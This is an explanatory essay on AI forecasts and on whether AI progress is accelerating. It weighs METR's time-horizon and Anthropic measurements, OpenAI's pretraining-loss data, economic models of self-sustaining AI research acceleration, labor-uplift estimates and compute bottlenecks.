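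In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described AI rapidly taking over AI research. They later added a note that 2027 was their single most likely year but their median dates were somewhat later, so they put more than half of the probability on years after 2027. When Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked the scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to 75%. AI's speedup of research was much further behind, at 17% of the prediction, according to a discussion at Second Thoughts, a newsletter. By November, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's findings that the speedup was five months ahead of the scenario. Such a large change in nine months probably reflects real acceleration, but it may also reflect a different way of measuring.

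Some famous predictions were too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists five whose deadlines have passed, and four of them failed. The failures include Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete and Elon Musk's that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site collects the "loudest" predictions, so its list is not a fair sample of all forecasts. It also grades near misses the same as large ones. For example, Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 failed, but by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of new code at Anthropic.

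Todd finds that over the past 18 months, superforecasters, people with the best records of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated the pace of AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. He suggests that what company leaders expected in six months took six to 18 months. He also notes that most forecasters, himself included, correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic growth by now.

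These results give some reason to move forecasts of capability earlier. But they are weaker evidence than the number of misses suggests, because many of the misses have the same cause. If progress sped up once and stayed fast, everyone who expected the old rate would be wrong about mathematics, programming and revenue at the same time. A forecaster who now assumes another surprise in the same direction could repeat Greenblatt's experience.

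### When everyone forecasts the same event

Lifland and colleagues used several methods to forecast when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive, and the results ranged from February 2027 to mid-2028. That range is only about 16 months, but most of the methods extend recent measurements of progress or automation, much of it at Anthropic. If those measurements are too high, several of the dates are too early for the same reason.

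Forecasts differ more between teams. METR's simpler model put the near-complete automation of AI research around 2032, about five years later than the AI Futures Project's date for a similar event. Some of that gap exists because METR published its model in February, before anyone had measured the acceleration.

People can also give very different answers to the same question. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked in *The AI expectations gap* whether AI would be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Among US adults, 39% expected it, compared with 91% of staff at Anthropic, which ran the survey. The staff may know more, since they use AI heavily and can see what is being developed, but people who choose to work at an AI company are also likely to be enthusiastic about AI. Experts also disagree with each other, even when the question is clear. When the Forecasting Research Institute's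 panel estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, a quarter of the experts said 81% or more and another quarter said 30% or less.

Forecasters can't be ranked simply from optimist to pessimist, because one who expects an early date for one milestone may expect a late date for another. In a comment on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster expected automated coding sooner than Eli Lifland did, but expected AI that beats top experts at everything later than Lifland did. These forecasts are consistent if skill at programming will be slow to carry over to other work.

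Specifying the event being forecast therefore removes the strangest gaps, such as the 69 years between forecasts for automating tasks and forecasts for automating occupations. Most forecasts made in 2026 that give a date for automating AI research fall between 2027 and the early 2030s. Metaculus forecasters give a range from 2028 to 2036 for a system that must also handle physical objects. People who expect current methods to stall may still put either event decades later, and a better definition would not change their minds, because they disagree with the others about how AI will progress.

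## Is AI progress accelerating?

Forecasters who expect automated AI research in 2027 mostly extrapolate from recent measurements of progress, so their dates are only as reliable as those measurements. Several groups have found that AI is improving faster than it used to, but they disagree about when the speedup began, how large it is, and whether it extends beyond one or two companies.

### Fast growth and accelerating growth

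If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every seven months, from one hour to two, then four, then eight, each step adds more hours than the last, but the doubling time stays the same. This growth is fast but predictable from the doubling time. Here, accelerating growth means that the doubling time gets shorter.

To turn a doubling time of *d* days into growth over a year, raise 2 to the number of doublings that fit into the year:

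growth in a year = 2^(365/*d*)

| Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 times |
| 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 131 days | 6.9 times |
| 105 days | 11 times |
| 89 days | 17 times |

Halving the doubling time squares the yearly growth factor, so shortening it from seven months to about 105 days raises that factor from 3.3 to 11. Small differences in doubling time also matter. METR rounds its original estimate of 196 days to seven months, although it is closer to six and a half.

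### Time horizons

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced it partly to explain why models that were beating experts on many benchmarks did not seem to help much with people's daily work. METR found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models of the time, could complete some tasks that take experts hours but could reliably complete only those that take a few minutes.

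METR starts with self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can score. It hires professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do most of the tasks as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results. It gives the model's chance of success, *P*, on a task that takes a person time *t*, and one can write it like this:

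*P* = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*H*)^*b*)

*H* is the time horizon. When *t* equals *H*, the chance of success is 50%. The number *b* sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer.

Todd writes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completes half of 14-hour tasks and 80% of one-hour tasks. A logistic curve of success rate against log task length through those two points has a slope, *b*, of about 0.53, which is very shallow. It predicts success on 96% of two-minute tasks and 40% of 30-hour tasks.

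A 14-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works alone. Agents usually finish several times faster than people when they succeed. The professionals who timed the tasks were new to them, as a new hire would be, so the horizon doesn't mean that the model can replace 14 hours of an experienced employee's work. The model's chance of success also varies across tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

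GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, could complete tasks that take a programmer about 30 seconds, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives these estimates for later models:

| Model | Released | Time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes |
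| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0–8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12.2 hours |

Opus 4.6 followed at about 14 hours. METR stopped giving precise estimates above 16 hours in May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

Long horizons are hard to measure partly because METR has few long tasks. In January 2026, only 31 of its 228 tasks took eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the times for the rest. Small changes in success rate also shift the estimated horizon a lot, because the curve relating success rate to task length is shallow. If Opus 4.6 had succeeded on 55% of 14-hour tasks instead of 50%, a curve of the same shape would have put its horizon above 20 hours, so a few lucky runs could look like months of progress.

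The choice of tasks also affects the trend. When METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The doubling time for models released since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131, although METR was measuring mostly the same models.

Even so, METR's estimates suggest acceleration on both collections of tasks. With the newer collection, the estimated doubling time is 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023, and 89 days since 2024. With the older one, it is 196, 165 and 109 days. The estimates since 2024 are based on the fewest models.

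METR has not found another acceleration in 2026. For their November update, Kinniment and colleagues tested public models on tasks that take people far longer than the old ones, including some that require more judgment. They found some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, so this is evidence of fast progress but not of further acceleration.

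### Capabilities indexes

The best-known capabilities index is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 37 benchmarks, according to Todd. A statistical model uses all the results together to estimate each benchmark's difficulty and each AI model's capability. Researchers can then compare an old model with a new one even if the two never took the same test, as long as other models' results connect the tests they did take.

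Epoch AI found that the best score on this index began rising 90% faster in April 2024. Growth in time horizons sped up by 40% that October. Both changes came around when companies began training "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and using much more reinforcement learning.

In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found acceleration in three of four measures. The exception was an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems on which a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Companies had not focused their recent training on conditions like these, which may be why progress there didn't speed up. If so, some of the acceleration on the other measures reflects what companies chose to train for and may not carry over to other work.

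An index also has no natural unit. Suppose three models, released a year apart, score 100, 110 and 130. The second year's gain looks twice as large as the first. But relabeling the lowest score as 90 would keep the models in the same order and make progress look steady. Psychologists have the same problem with IQ, since nobody can show that going from 85 to 100 adds as much intelligence as going from 115 to 130. "Twice as fast" on an index means twice as many points a year, and the statistical model determines what a point is.

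### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's study of Anthropic could go further than public indexes because it covered models the company had not released. A METR team equivalent to two and a half full-time employees spent eleven weeks at the company, from August 12 to October 29, 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analyzing the data.

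The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. METR estimates that since October 2025 scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall range, which also accounts for other evidence, is 1.3 to 3 times.

Other reasonable ways of analyzing the scores gave results from 1.1, which is hardly an acceleration, to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

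METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If the rate of progress rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, and progress without it would be about 1.18 times the old rate, assuming the causes simply add up, which they may not. METR is less sure about the beginning of the speedup in late 2025, when other factors probably played a larger part. But it is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

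Readers can inspect the index scores behind the estimate of 1.9, but they have to take the 80% on trust. Cotra notes that METR's reasons for crediting AI are redacted, along with most of the evidence that METR found most informative. But METR writes that much of the redacted evidence "had multiple plausible interpretations," and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together.

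### A single jump, or a faster pace?

Months before METR's study, Claude Mythos Preview made many people suspect that AI progress was accelerating. Todd estimated that it represented about six months of progress on Anthropic's index in only two months. Another analysis, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, estimated a larger gain. Both considered whether Anthropic had simply built an unusually large model. Mythos cost users about five times as much as earlier models, so Todd thought it might be about five times larger.

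A company that does this gets a single jump and then goes back to its old pace. If Anthropic normally gained 15 points a year on its index and an exceptionally large model added 10 more, the year's total would be 25 points, or 1.7 times the normal rate. The following year's gain would be 15 again. (The numbers are invented.)

Mowshowitz accepts that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could explain the data this way. That explanation is much harder to support once the internal models are included, because they kept improving quickly after Mythos. Including them also raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to 1.9.

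A mixture of the two explanations also fits. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform*, a page on the LessWrong forum, and found that the data match a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier pace. If so, the lasting acceleration is real but smaller than METR's main figure.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist raises a more serious doubt in a comment on METR's study, posted to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), another LessWrong page. OpenAI was responsible for the 2024 speedup in the industry's best scores. Anthropic's pace also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. Each company therefore sped up once, at a different time, and the industry as a whole did not double its speed twice. Few people credited coding agents with OpenAI's speedup, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough, so perhaps the later speedup also came from large-scale training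 of reasoning models, which reached Anthropic later.

METR's judgment that AI caused most of the current speedup counts against this explanation, but the evidence for that judgment is not public. A single year of data is too little to tell the two explanations apart. If Anthropic was catching up with a better training method, its scores should keep rising along a straight line at the new, steeper slope. If AI is speeding up the research that produces better AI, the slope should keep getting steeper.

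### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Two and a half weeks after METR's study came out, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models, which measures how badly they predict text they have not seen. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) justifies using this measure by arguing that most of a model's intelligence comes from pretraining, and that later methods mostly harness it.

OpenAI measured 13 models on the same sample of its own code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). OpenAI writes that a model began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76. It expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70.

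These tiny-looking differences are easier to picture as probabilities. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as researchers usually do, a model with a loss of *L* typically gives the correct next piece of text a probability of e^(−*L*). This probability is 37% for GPT-3.5, 40% for GPT-4, 47% at a loss of 0.76, and about 50% in the range where OpenAI expects the next large change.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the old rate and less than six months at the new one. The change is even more surprising because each further reduction in loss normally requires much more computing power than the last.

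Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes OpenAI's chart as confirmation that companies can still get better models from pretraining. This conclusion is reasonable, but it is much weaker than the claim that AI progress has accelerated sevenfold. Nobody has a formula that converts loss into useful abilities, so loss falling seven times as fast does not mean that models improve seven times as fast.

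The old rate may also be a poor baseline. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman described Spud, the OpenAI model behind the sudden drop, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied a backlog of ideas and used computing power it had previously been unable to use.

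The published numbers fit the catch-up explanation fairly well. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 alone, more than it falls in three years along the slow line. Progress must have been very uneven, with little improvement for some of the time after GPT-4. Over the roughly three and a half years between GPT-4 and the 0.76 model, loss fell by an average of about 0.04 a year, nearly twice the slow rate but far below the fast one. gw doesn't insist that catching up is the right explanation, only that METR should have treated it as the default.

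Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan published in December, also falls over time. The two companies' figures are directly comparable only if they test their models on the same text, because some text is much easier to predict.

### Discoveries and revenue

Researchers can also look for acceleration in what people achieve with AI. In August 2026, METR's Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush used public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to examine whether language models had sped up discovery. Their study appears in *Notes*, where METR publishes its rougher research.

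Discoveries have an advantage over benchmark scores because a company cannot easily train a model to prove new theorems or find unknown software flaws without making it more useful. But the number of discoveries also depends on how hard people look. If a company used the same model to search ten times as many programs, it would probably find many more flaws. A simple count also gives trivial flaws and theorems the same weight as major ones.

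AI apparently solved a Millennium Prize problem a month after the August study, so records that end in the summer, including that study's, miss some of the most important evidence, particularly in mathematics.

Revenue is another measure, and Todd's favorite, because companies can't fake it as easily as a benchmark score. Revenue growth seems to be clearly accelerating. In the spring, Todd calculated that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's, grew by a factor of 3.2 in 2024 and 4.7 in 2025, and was growing by a factor of 8 per year in early 2026.

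But much of this acceleration could come from a change in the mix of companies. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. Suppose one company starts with revenue of 90 and triples it every year, while another starts with 10 and multiplies it by ten. Their combined revenue goes from 100 to 370, then 1,810, then 12,430. It grows by a factor of 3.7 in the first year, 4.9 in the second and 6.9 in the third, even though neither company's growth rate has changed. The best score in an industry can start rising faster in the same way when a faster-improving company takes the lead.

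Todd also looked at the price of renting AI chips, which had been falling by about 30% a year but rose by 30% over four months in early 2026. People will pay more for a chip if the AI that runs on it does more valuable work, but a rush of new customers could also raise the price without any improvement in the models. Todd concluded at the time that it was too early to tell whether AI progress was accelerating.

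### What benchmark scores leave out

METR's main estimate for Anthropic covers only tasks with clear instructions and clear answers. Even in programming, METR found that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes that recent agents wrote for SWE-bench, although those fixes had passed the automatic tests.

The difference is larger on tasks for which nobody can write a test. Newsroom America reports that in one part of METR's November update, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show that models' judgment lags behind their coding. Finding out whether it is also improving more slowly would require testing several generations of models on the same tasks.

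In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares forecasts with records that OpenAI and Google have published about their own use of AI. He converted index scores into time horizons, the length of task a model can complete with an 80% success rate. He found that these horizons were 33 times as long as the horizon on real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google.

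The 33-fold gap is a serious problem for anyone who treats a benchmark horizon as a description of office work, which METR itself warns against because its tasks are much cleaner than most jobs. A constant gap would not count against acceleration, because a measure can be far too high and still rise at the right rate. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing. He found that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. Four months is a short period, but evidence of this kind could show that AI is improving faster on benchmarks than at useful work.

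Benchmarks can also hide inconsistency. The horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 falls from 14 hours to one hour when it must succeed 80% of the time instead of 50%, and many employers would want better than 80%. METR does not report a horizon for 99% success because measuring it accurately would require many more tasks, and very short ones.

Even a small error rate adds up over a long job. If a model answered correctly 97% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get five answers in a row right only about 86% of the time (0.97⁵ ≈ 0.86). An agent that needed 50 such steps and could not correct its mistakes would finish the job successfully about 22% of the time.

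However, models seem to be getting more consistent. METR reports that the time horizon for 80% success has followed a very similar trend to the one for 50%, so reliability has improved along with capability, at least on METR's tasks.

Companies can also make progress look faster by tuning their models to benchmarks. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Anthropic may optimize more for its internal benchmarks than for Epoch's independent ones. METR, by contrast, thinks Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Outsiders can't settle the question while the most recent models remain inside the company.

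### Which measures agree

The changes in pace are easier to compare side by side:

| Measure | Whose models | When progress sped up | New rate compared with the old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Best across the industry | April 2024 | 1.9 times |
| METR's time horizon | Best across the industry | October 2024 | 1.4 times |
| Index based on WeirdML | Several developers | No acceleration found | – |
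| Anthropic's index | Anthropic, including unreleased models | October 2025 | 1.9 times |
| Pretraining loss | OpenAI | February 2026 | 7.1 times |

The evidence for a speedup in 2024 is good, because two measures built in different ways both show it and there is a plausible cause. The measures are not fully independent, since both test the kind of checkable work that reasoning models do well. The speedup was also not universal, as it did not appear on WeirdML.

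The evidence for a second speedup is newer and comes from two companies. Anthropic's index and OpenAI's loss began to improve faster within a few months of each other, even though they measure different things. But the Epoch index and METR's MCI show no matching speedup, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

Unreleased models could explain why Anthropic's index differs from the public ones. They can't explain the conflicting results for OpenAI, because Cotra, Denain and Cunningham left OpenAI's internal model out of their calculation. On December 5, METR researchers offered another explanation as a hypothesis. Models differ in how much they benefit from writing longer answers, including their reasoning. Benchmark scores include that benefit, but pretraining loss does not. An older model that gained a lot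 from long reasoning could therefore score almost as well as a newer one that was much better at predicting text.

If Anthropic's acceleration is as large as METR thinks, the public indexes should rise faster once the company releases the models behind it. If Anthropic keeps its best models for internal use, outsiders may not see the change until well after it has happened.

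## Will faster progress feed on itself?

If AI caused most of the speedup at Anthropic, as METR believes, then faster research is producing better AI, which should make research faster again. Most forecasts of superintelligence within a few years depend on this loop. But the loop may not sustain itself, because each discovery gives researchers better AI but also leaves one fewer easy discovery to make. Progress will keep accelerating only if the first effect is larger.

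### When the loop sustains itself

Economists built models of this kind to study ordinary innovation, and Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, adapt them to AI. A simple version with two inputs, research labor and computing power for experiments, looks like this:

*g* = *k* × *L*^*a* × *E*^(1 − *a*) ÷ *A*^*b*

- *A* is algorithmic efficiency. When it doubles, a company can train an equally capable model with half the computing power.
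- *g* is the pace of progress, or how many times *A* doubles in a year.
- *L* is research labor, which includes work by people and by AI.
- *E* is the computing power available for experiments.
- *a*, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight of labor relative to experiments.
- *b* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.
- *k* is a constant that sets the scale.

Suppose labor and experiments matter equally (*a* = ½) and each doubling of efficiency makes the next one 1.5 times as hard. The company hires nobody and buys no chips, so its pace depends only on how much research its AI can do. The first doubling takes 12 months. (All these numbers are invented.)

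If each doubling produces AI good enough to double the company's research labor, its total research effort rises by a factor of √2, or about 1.41. That is less than the factor of 1.5 needed to keep pace, so the next doubling takes 12 × 1.5 ÷ 1.41 = 12.7 months rather than 12. If labor triples instead, effort rises by a factor of √3, or about 1.73, and the next doubling takes 10.4 months.

| Doubling of efficiency | Labor doubles each time | Labor triples each time |
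|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 12.7 months | 10.4 months |
| Third | 13.5 months | 9.0 months |
| Fourth | 14.3 months | 7.8 months |

The tipping point is 1.5², or 2.25. If labor grows by more than that with each doubling, progress accelerates, and if it grows by less, progress slows. In general, if labor is proportional to *A*^*c*, progress accelerates without any extra computing power when

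*a* × *c* > *b*

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses a similar condition as a "reproduction number." As with an epidemic, self-improvement grows if the number is above one and fades if it is below. The condition does not refer to any level of intelligence, so researchers can ask whether self-improvement sustains itself without deciding whether a model is an AGI.

Cunningham and colleagues ask about "self-sustaining acceleration" and avoid the term "recursive self-improvement" because people use it inconsistently. They point out that automating all AI research would not guarantee such acceleration, since progress at a company with no human researchers could still slow if ideas got harder to find fast enough. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration can also hold for a year and then fail, because the strength of each link in the feedback loop can change.

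### From twice the progress to ten times the labor

The day after METR published its study of Anthropic, Cotra calculated how much AI must be helping the company's researchers if it has doubled the overall pace of progress. In three steps, she arrived at about tenfold.

The first step separates algorithms from computing power. In Anthropic's example, doubling the pace means effective compute grows 81-fold in a year instead of ninefold. If training compute still triples, as in a normal year, algorithmic efficiency has to grow 27-fold. That is three triplings instead of one, so algorithmic progress must be three times as fast. If algorithms normally account for two-thirds of progress instead of half, it must be 2.5 times as fast. Cotra considers a factor of 2.5 to 3 reasonable, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speedup and AI's part in it are both uncertain.

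In the second step, she assumes that labor and experiment compute matter equally, as in the example above. Progress then rises with the square root of labor, so making algorithmic progress two to three times as fast requires four to nine times the labor.

The third step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. In normal times a company offsets this by hiring people and buying chips. When research speeds up, the easy ideas run out sooner, but the human workforce still grows at about its old rate. AI's help must therefore keep increasing just to hold the new pace. Cotra guesses that after several months at that pace, the labor uplift has to be around 10.

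Cotra means that it would be as if researchers lived through ten days for every day that passed outside the company. That is more than giving each researcher a team of ten, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one. She calls the number very uncertain but notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a 12-fold uplift, approximately. Their reports are weak support, because people are poor judges of how fast they would have worked without a tool they use all day.

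The result depends heavily on the first two steps. This table leaves out the third and shows the labor uplift needed to double overall progress:

| Algorithms' share of normal progress | Labor has 30% of the weight | Labor has 50% | Labor has 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-half | 39 | 9 | 4.8 |
| Two-thirds | 21 | 6.3 | 3.7 |
| All of it | 10 | 4 | 2.7 |

The required labor uplift depends just as much on the measured speedup. If the weights are equal and algorithms provide half of normal progress, the low end of METR's range (a 1.3-fold speedup) requires a 2.6-fold labor uplift, and the high end (3-fold) requires a 25-fold uplift.

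Cotra also assumes that experiment compute kept growing at its old rate. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, doubts this, because a company whose researchers work faster has a strong incentive to give them more chips. If labor and experiment compute are weighted equally, tripling algorithmic progress takes either nine times the labor alone or three times as much of both. Tadepalli weights labor at 0.55 and compute at 0.45, and concludes that AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration, while METR estimates about 80%.

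This argument infers what Anthropic did from what it had reason to do, and Anthropic may not have been able to get the chips. But the argument could still hold even though METR is confident that faster growth in *training* compute did not cause the speedup, because compute for experiments is separate. If Tadepalli is right, part of the acceleration came from more chips, so the loop is weaker than it looks. A law limiting computing power for research would then also slow progress more.

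Cotra's most alarming conclusion is that, if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. The tenfold uplift alone cannot establish this. Her third step implies that if the uplift stayed at 10, progress would slow back toward its old rate. For the acceleration to compound, the uplift has to keep rising fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of the research.

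### How much of the research AI does

Cotra infers the labor uplift from the pace of progress, but Anthropic has published more direct evidence. *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

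Anthropic concedes that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Coding is only part of research. Suppose a researcher spends half her time on code and half on reading, planning and interpreting results, and every project needs both in fixed proportions. Even if AI wrote all her code instantly, she could finish only twice as many projects, which would need only twice as much code. An eightfold increase in code therefore means that these assumptions are wrong or that much of the extra code does little for research.

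AI may increase the amount of code people write by more than it speeds up progress. It makes code so quick to write that people use it for work they would once have skipped, such as small tools and long-delayed repairs. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge thought this would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but they didn't save Anthropic four years of work, because nobody would have spent that long on them. Similarly, a reader of a note by METR's Thomas Kwa said that his own team could test more product ideas but found good ones about as often as before. Redwood Research has argued that AI lets people generate lots of code of very low value, so even a company where AI writes 90% of the code may get less than a twofold gain from it.

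Kwa (2026) still thinks the code is some evidence of higher productivity. He calculates that if each line is as good and as concise as before, every standard economic model he tried implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled what Anthropic's researchers get done. Some of his colleagues disagree, and the assumption about quality is a large one. Anthropic says many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026.

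Anthropic also asked 130 research staff in March how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, which Anthropic thinks is somewhat too high.

According to Anthropic's September figures, Claude led 26% of the work. If it had taken over that share completely and the rest had taken as long as before, researchers would be at most 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). A speedup of around 10 times would therefore have to come mostly from work that people and AI do together.

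### Chips for experiments

A researcher with a new idea usually has to train a model to find out whether it works. In Cotra's calculation, more labor can always make up for a shortage of chips, but with diminishing returns, so a hundred times the labor gives ten times the progress. In a more pessimistic model, testing each idea takes a certain amount of computing power, so more labor adds nothing once all the chips are in use.

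Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to use changes in the relative prices of researchers and chips to find out which model is closer to the truth. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. The models are hard to tell apart using past data because AI companies have expanded their staff and their stock of chips together. But the models predict very different outcomes if AI multiplies the labor and the chips don't keep up.

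A company can free up only limited computing by reassigning chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. Diverting all of that would have given other research only about 11% more computing. AI systems that do research also need chips, which leaves fewer for experiments. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

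A company could also buy more chips with the money its AI earns. Cunningham and colleagues think this second loop, from better AI to more revenue to more computing power, is already operating at AI companies. It is slower than the loop through algorithms because chips and data centers take time to build. They cite a report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026.

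### Research judgment

Better judgment would let researchers make more progress with the same chips, because they would need fewer experiments. Anthropic argues that AI would bring compounding acceleration even if Claude never developed good judgment, because people could concentrate on choosing directions and leave everything else to Claude. That speedup would be large but limited. If choosing directions takes 5% of a researcher's time (an invented figure), handing over the other 95% makes her at most 20 times as productive. Near that limit, better AI adds little to her productivity, so the feedback loop weakens.

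There are signs that Claude's judgment is improving. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had made a poor choice about what to do next, and asked various models what they would have done instead. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged the answers. Claude Opus 4.5 beat the human choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview, five months later, beat it 64% of the time. These results can be used to compare the models with each other, but they do not show that Claude has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researchers had chosen badly.

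*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) made a fairer comparison with people. It set eight AI research problems, such as choosing training data for a small language model. The model being tested designed each experiment and interpreted the results, while another AI agent, the same one in every run, wrote the code. This separated judgment from programming skill. Each attempt could use one chip for up to 40 hours. The study also paid 24 experts to study the relevant research and had them direct the same coding agent under the same limits, without AI advice. The best expert attempt on each problem became the standard for comparison.

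Each model's score, called its multiplier, compares the computing it needed to reach a result with the computing an expert needed. If the expert used 40 hours of computing and the model used 20, the multiplier was 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary. The best models' multiplier doubled every 14 months between 2023 and December 2025, and has doubled every three months since then.

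The quality of the final results, relative to the expert's, shows no such acceleration and has doubled about every 14.6 months throughout. Both findings can be true because most attempts improve quickly at first and slowly later. If an expert spends the last 20 hours on a small gain, a slightly better model might match the expert's final result in half the time. The three-month doubling is therefore good evidence that AI is getting better at saving computing power, but much weaker evidence that its solutions are improving ever faster.

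Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI model classify 540 of the solutions by originality. Most of the better ones combined known methods, and none contained a component new to the research literature. None of the experts' solutions did either, so the lack of inventions may be due more to the 40-hour problems than to the limits of AI.

The models did have weaknesses. The strongest human attempts began by measuring how much results varied by chance, then ignored any smaller improvement. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a result was due to chance. In real research, the scoring method is usually hidden. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid it on four of the problems, the multipliers of two models fell by about half, though four problems are too few to be sure of the size of the drop.

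*TasteVal* also does not test whether AI can choose a problem worth solving. In the study by Kapoor, Narayanan and their colleagues, agents working on open research questions gave up their most ambitious aims within a day. Together, the two studies suggest that AI has become very good at working on well-defined problems but is still poor at deciding what to do when nobody has defined the problem.

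### Training time and harder ideas

Some steps take time however good the researchers are. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a new model takes six months of research and then a three-month training run. Making the research ten times as fast would cut the total from nine months to 3.6, so the company would move only 2.5 times as fast. It could partly avoid the wait by continuing to train a model it already has, or by using better algorithms to shorten the run. But experiments involve shorter waits of the same kind. More chips let a company run more experiments at once, but researchers still have to wait for one round to finish before they can use its results to design the next.

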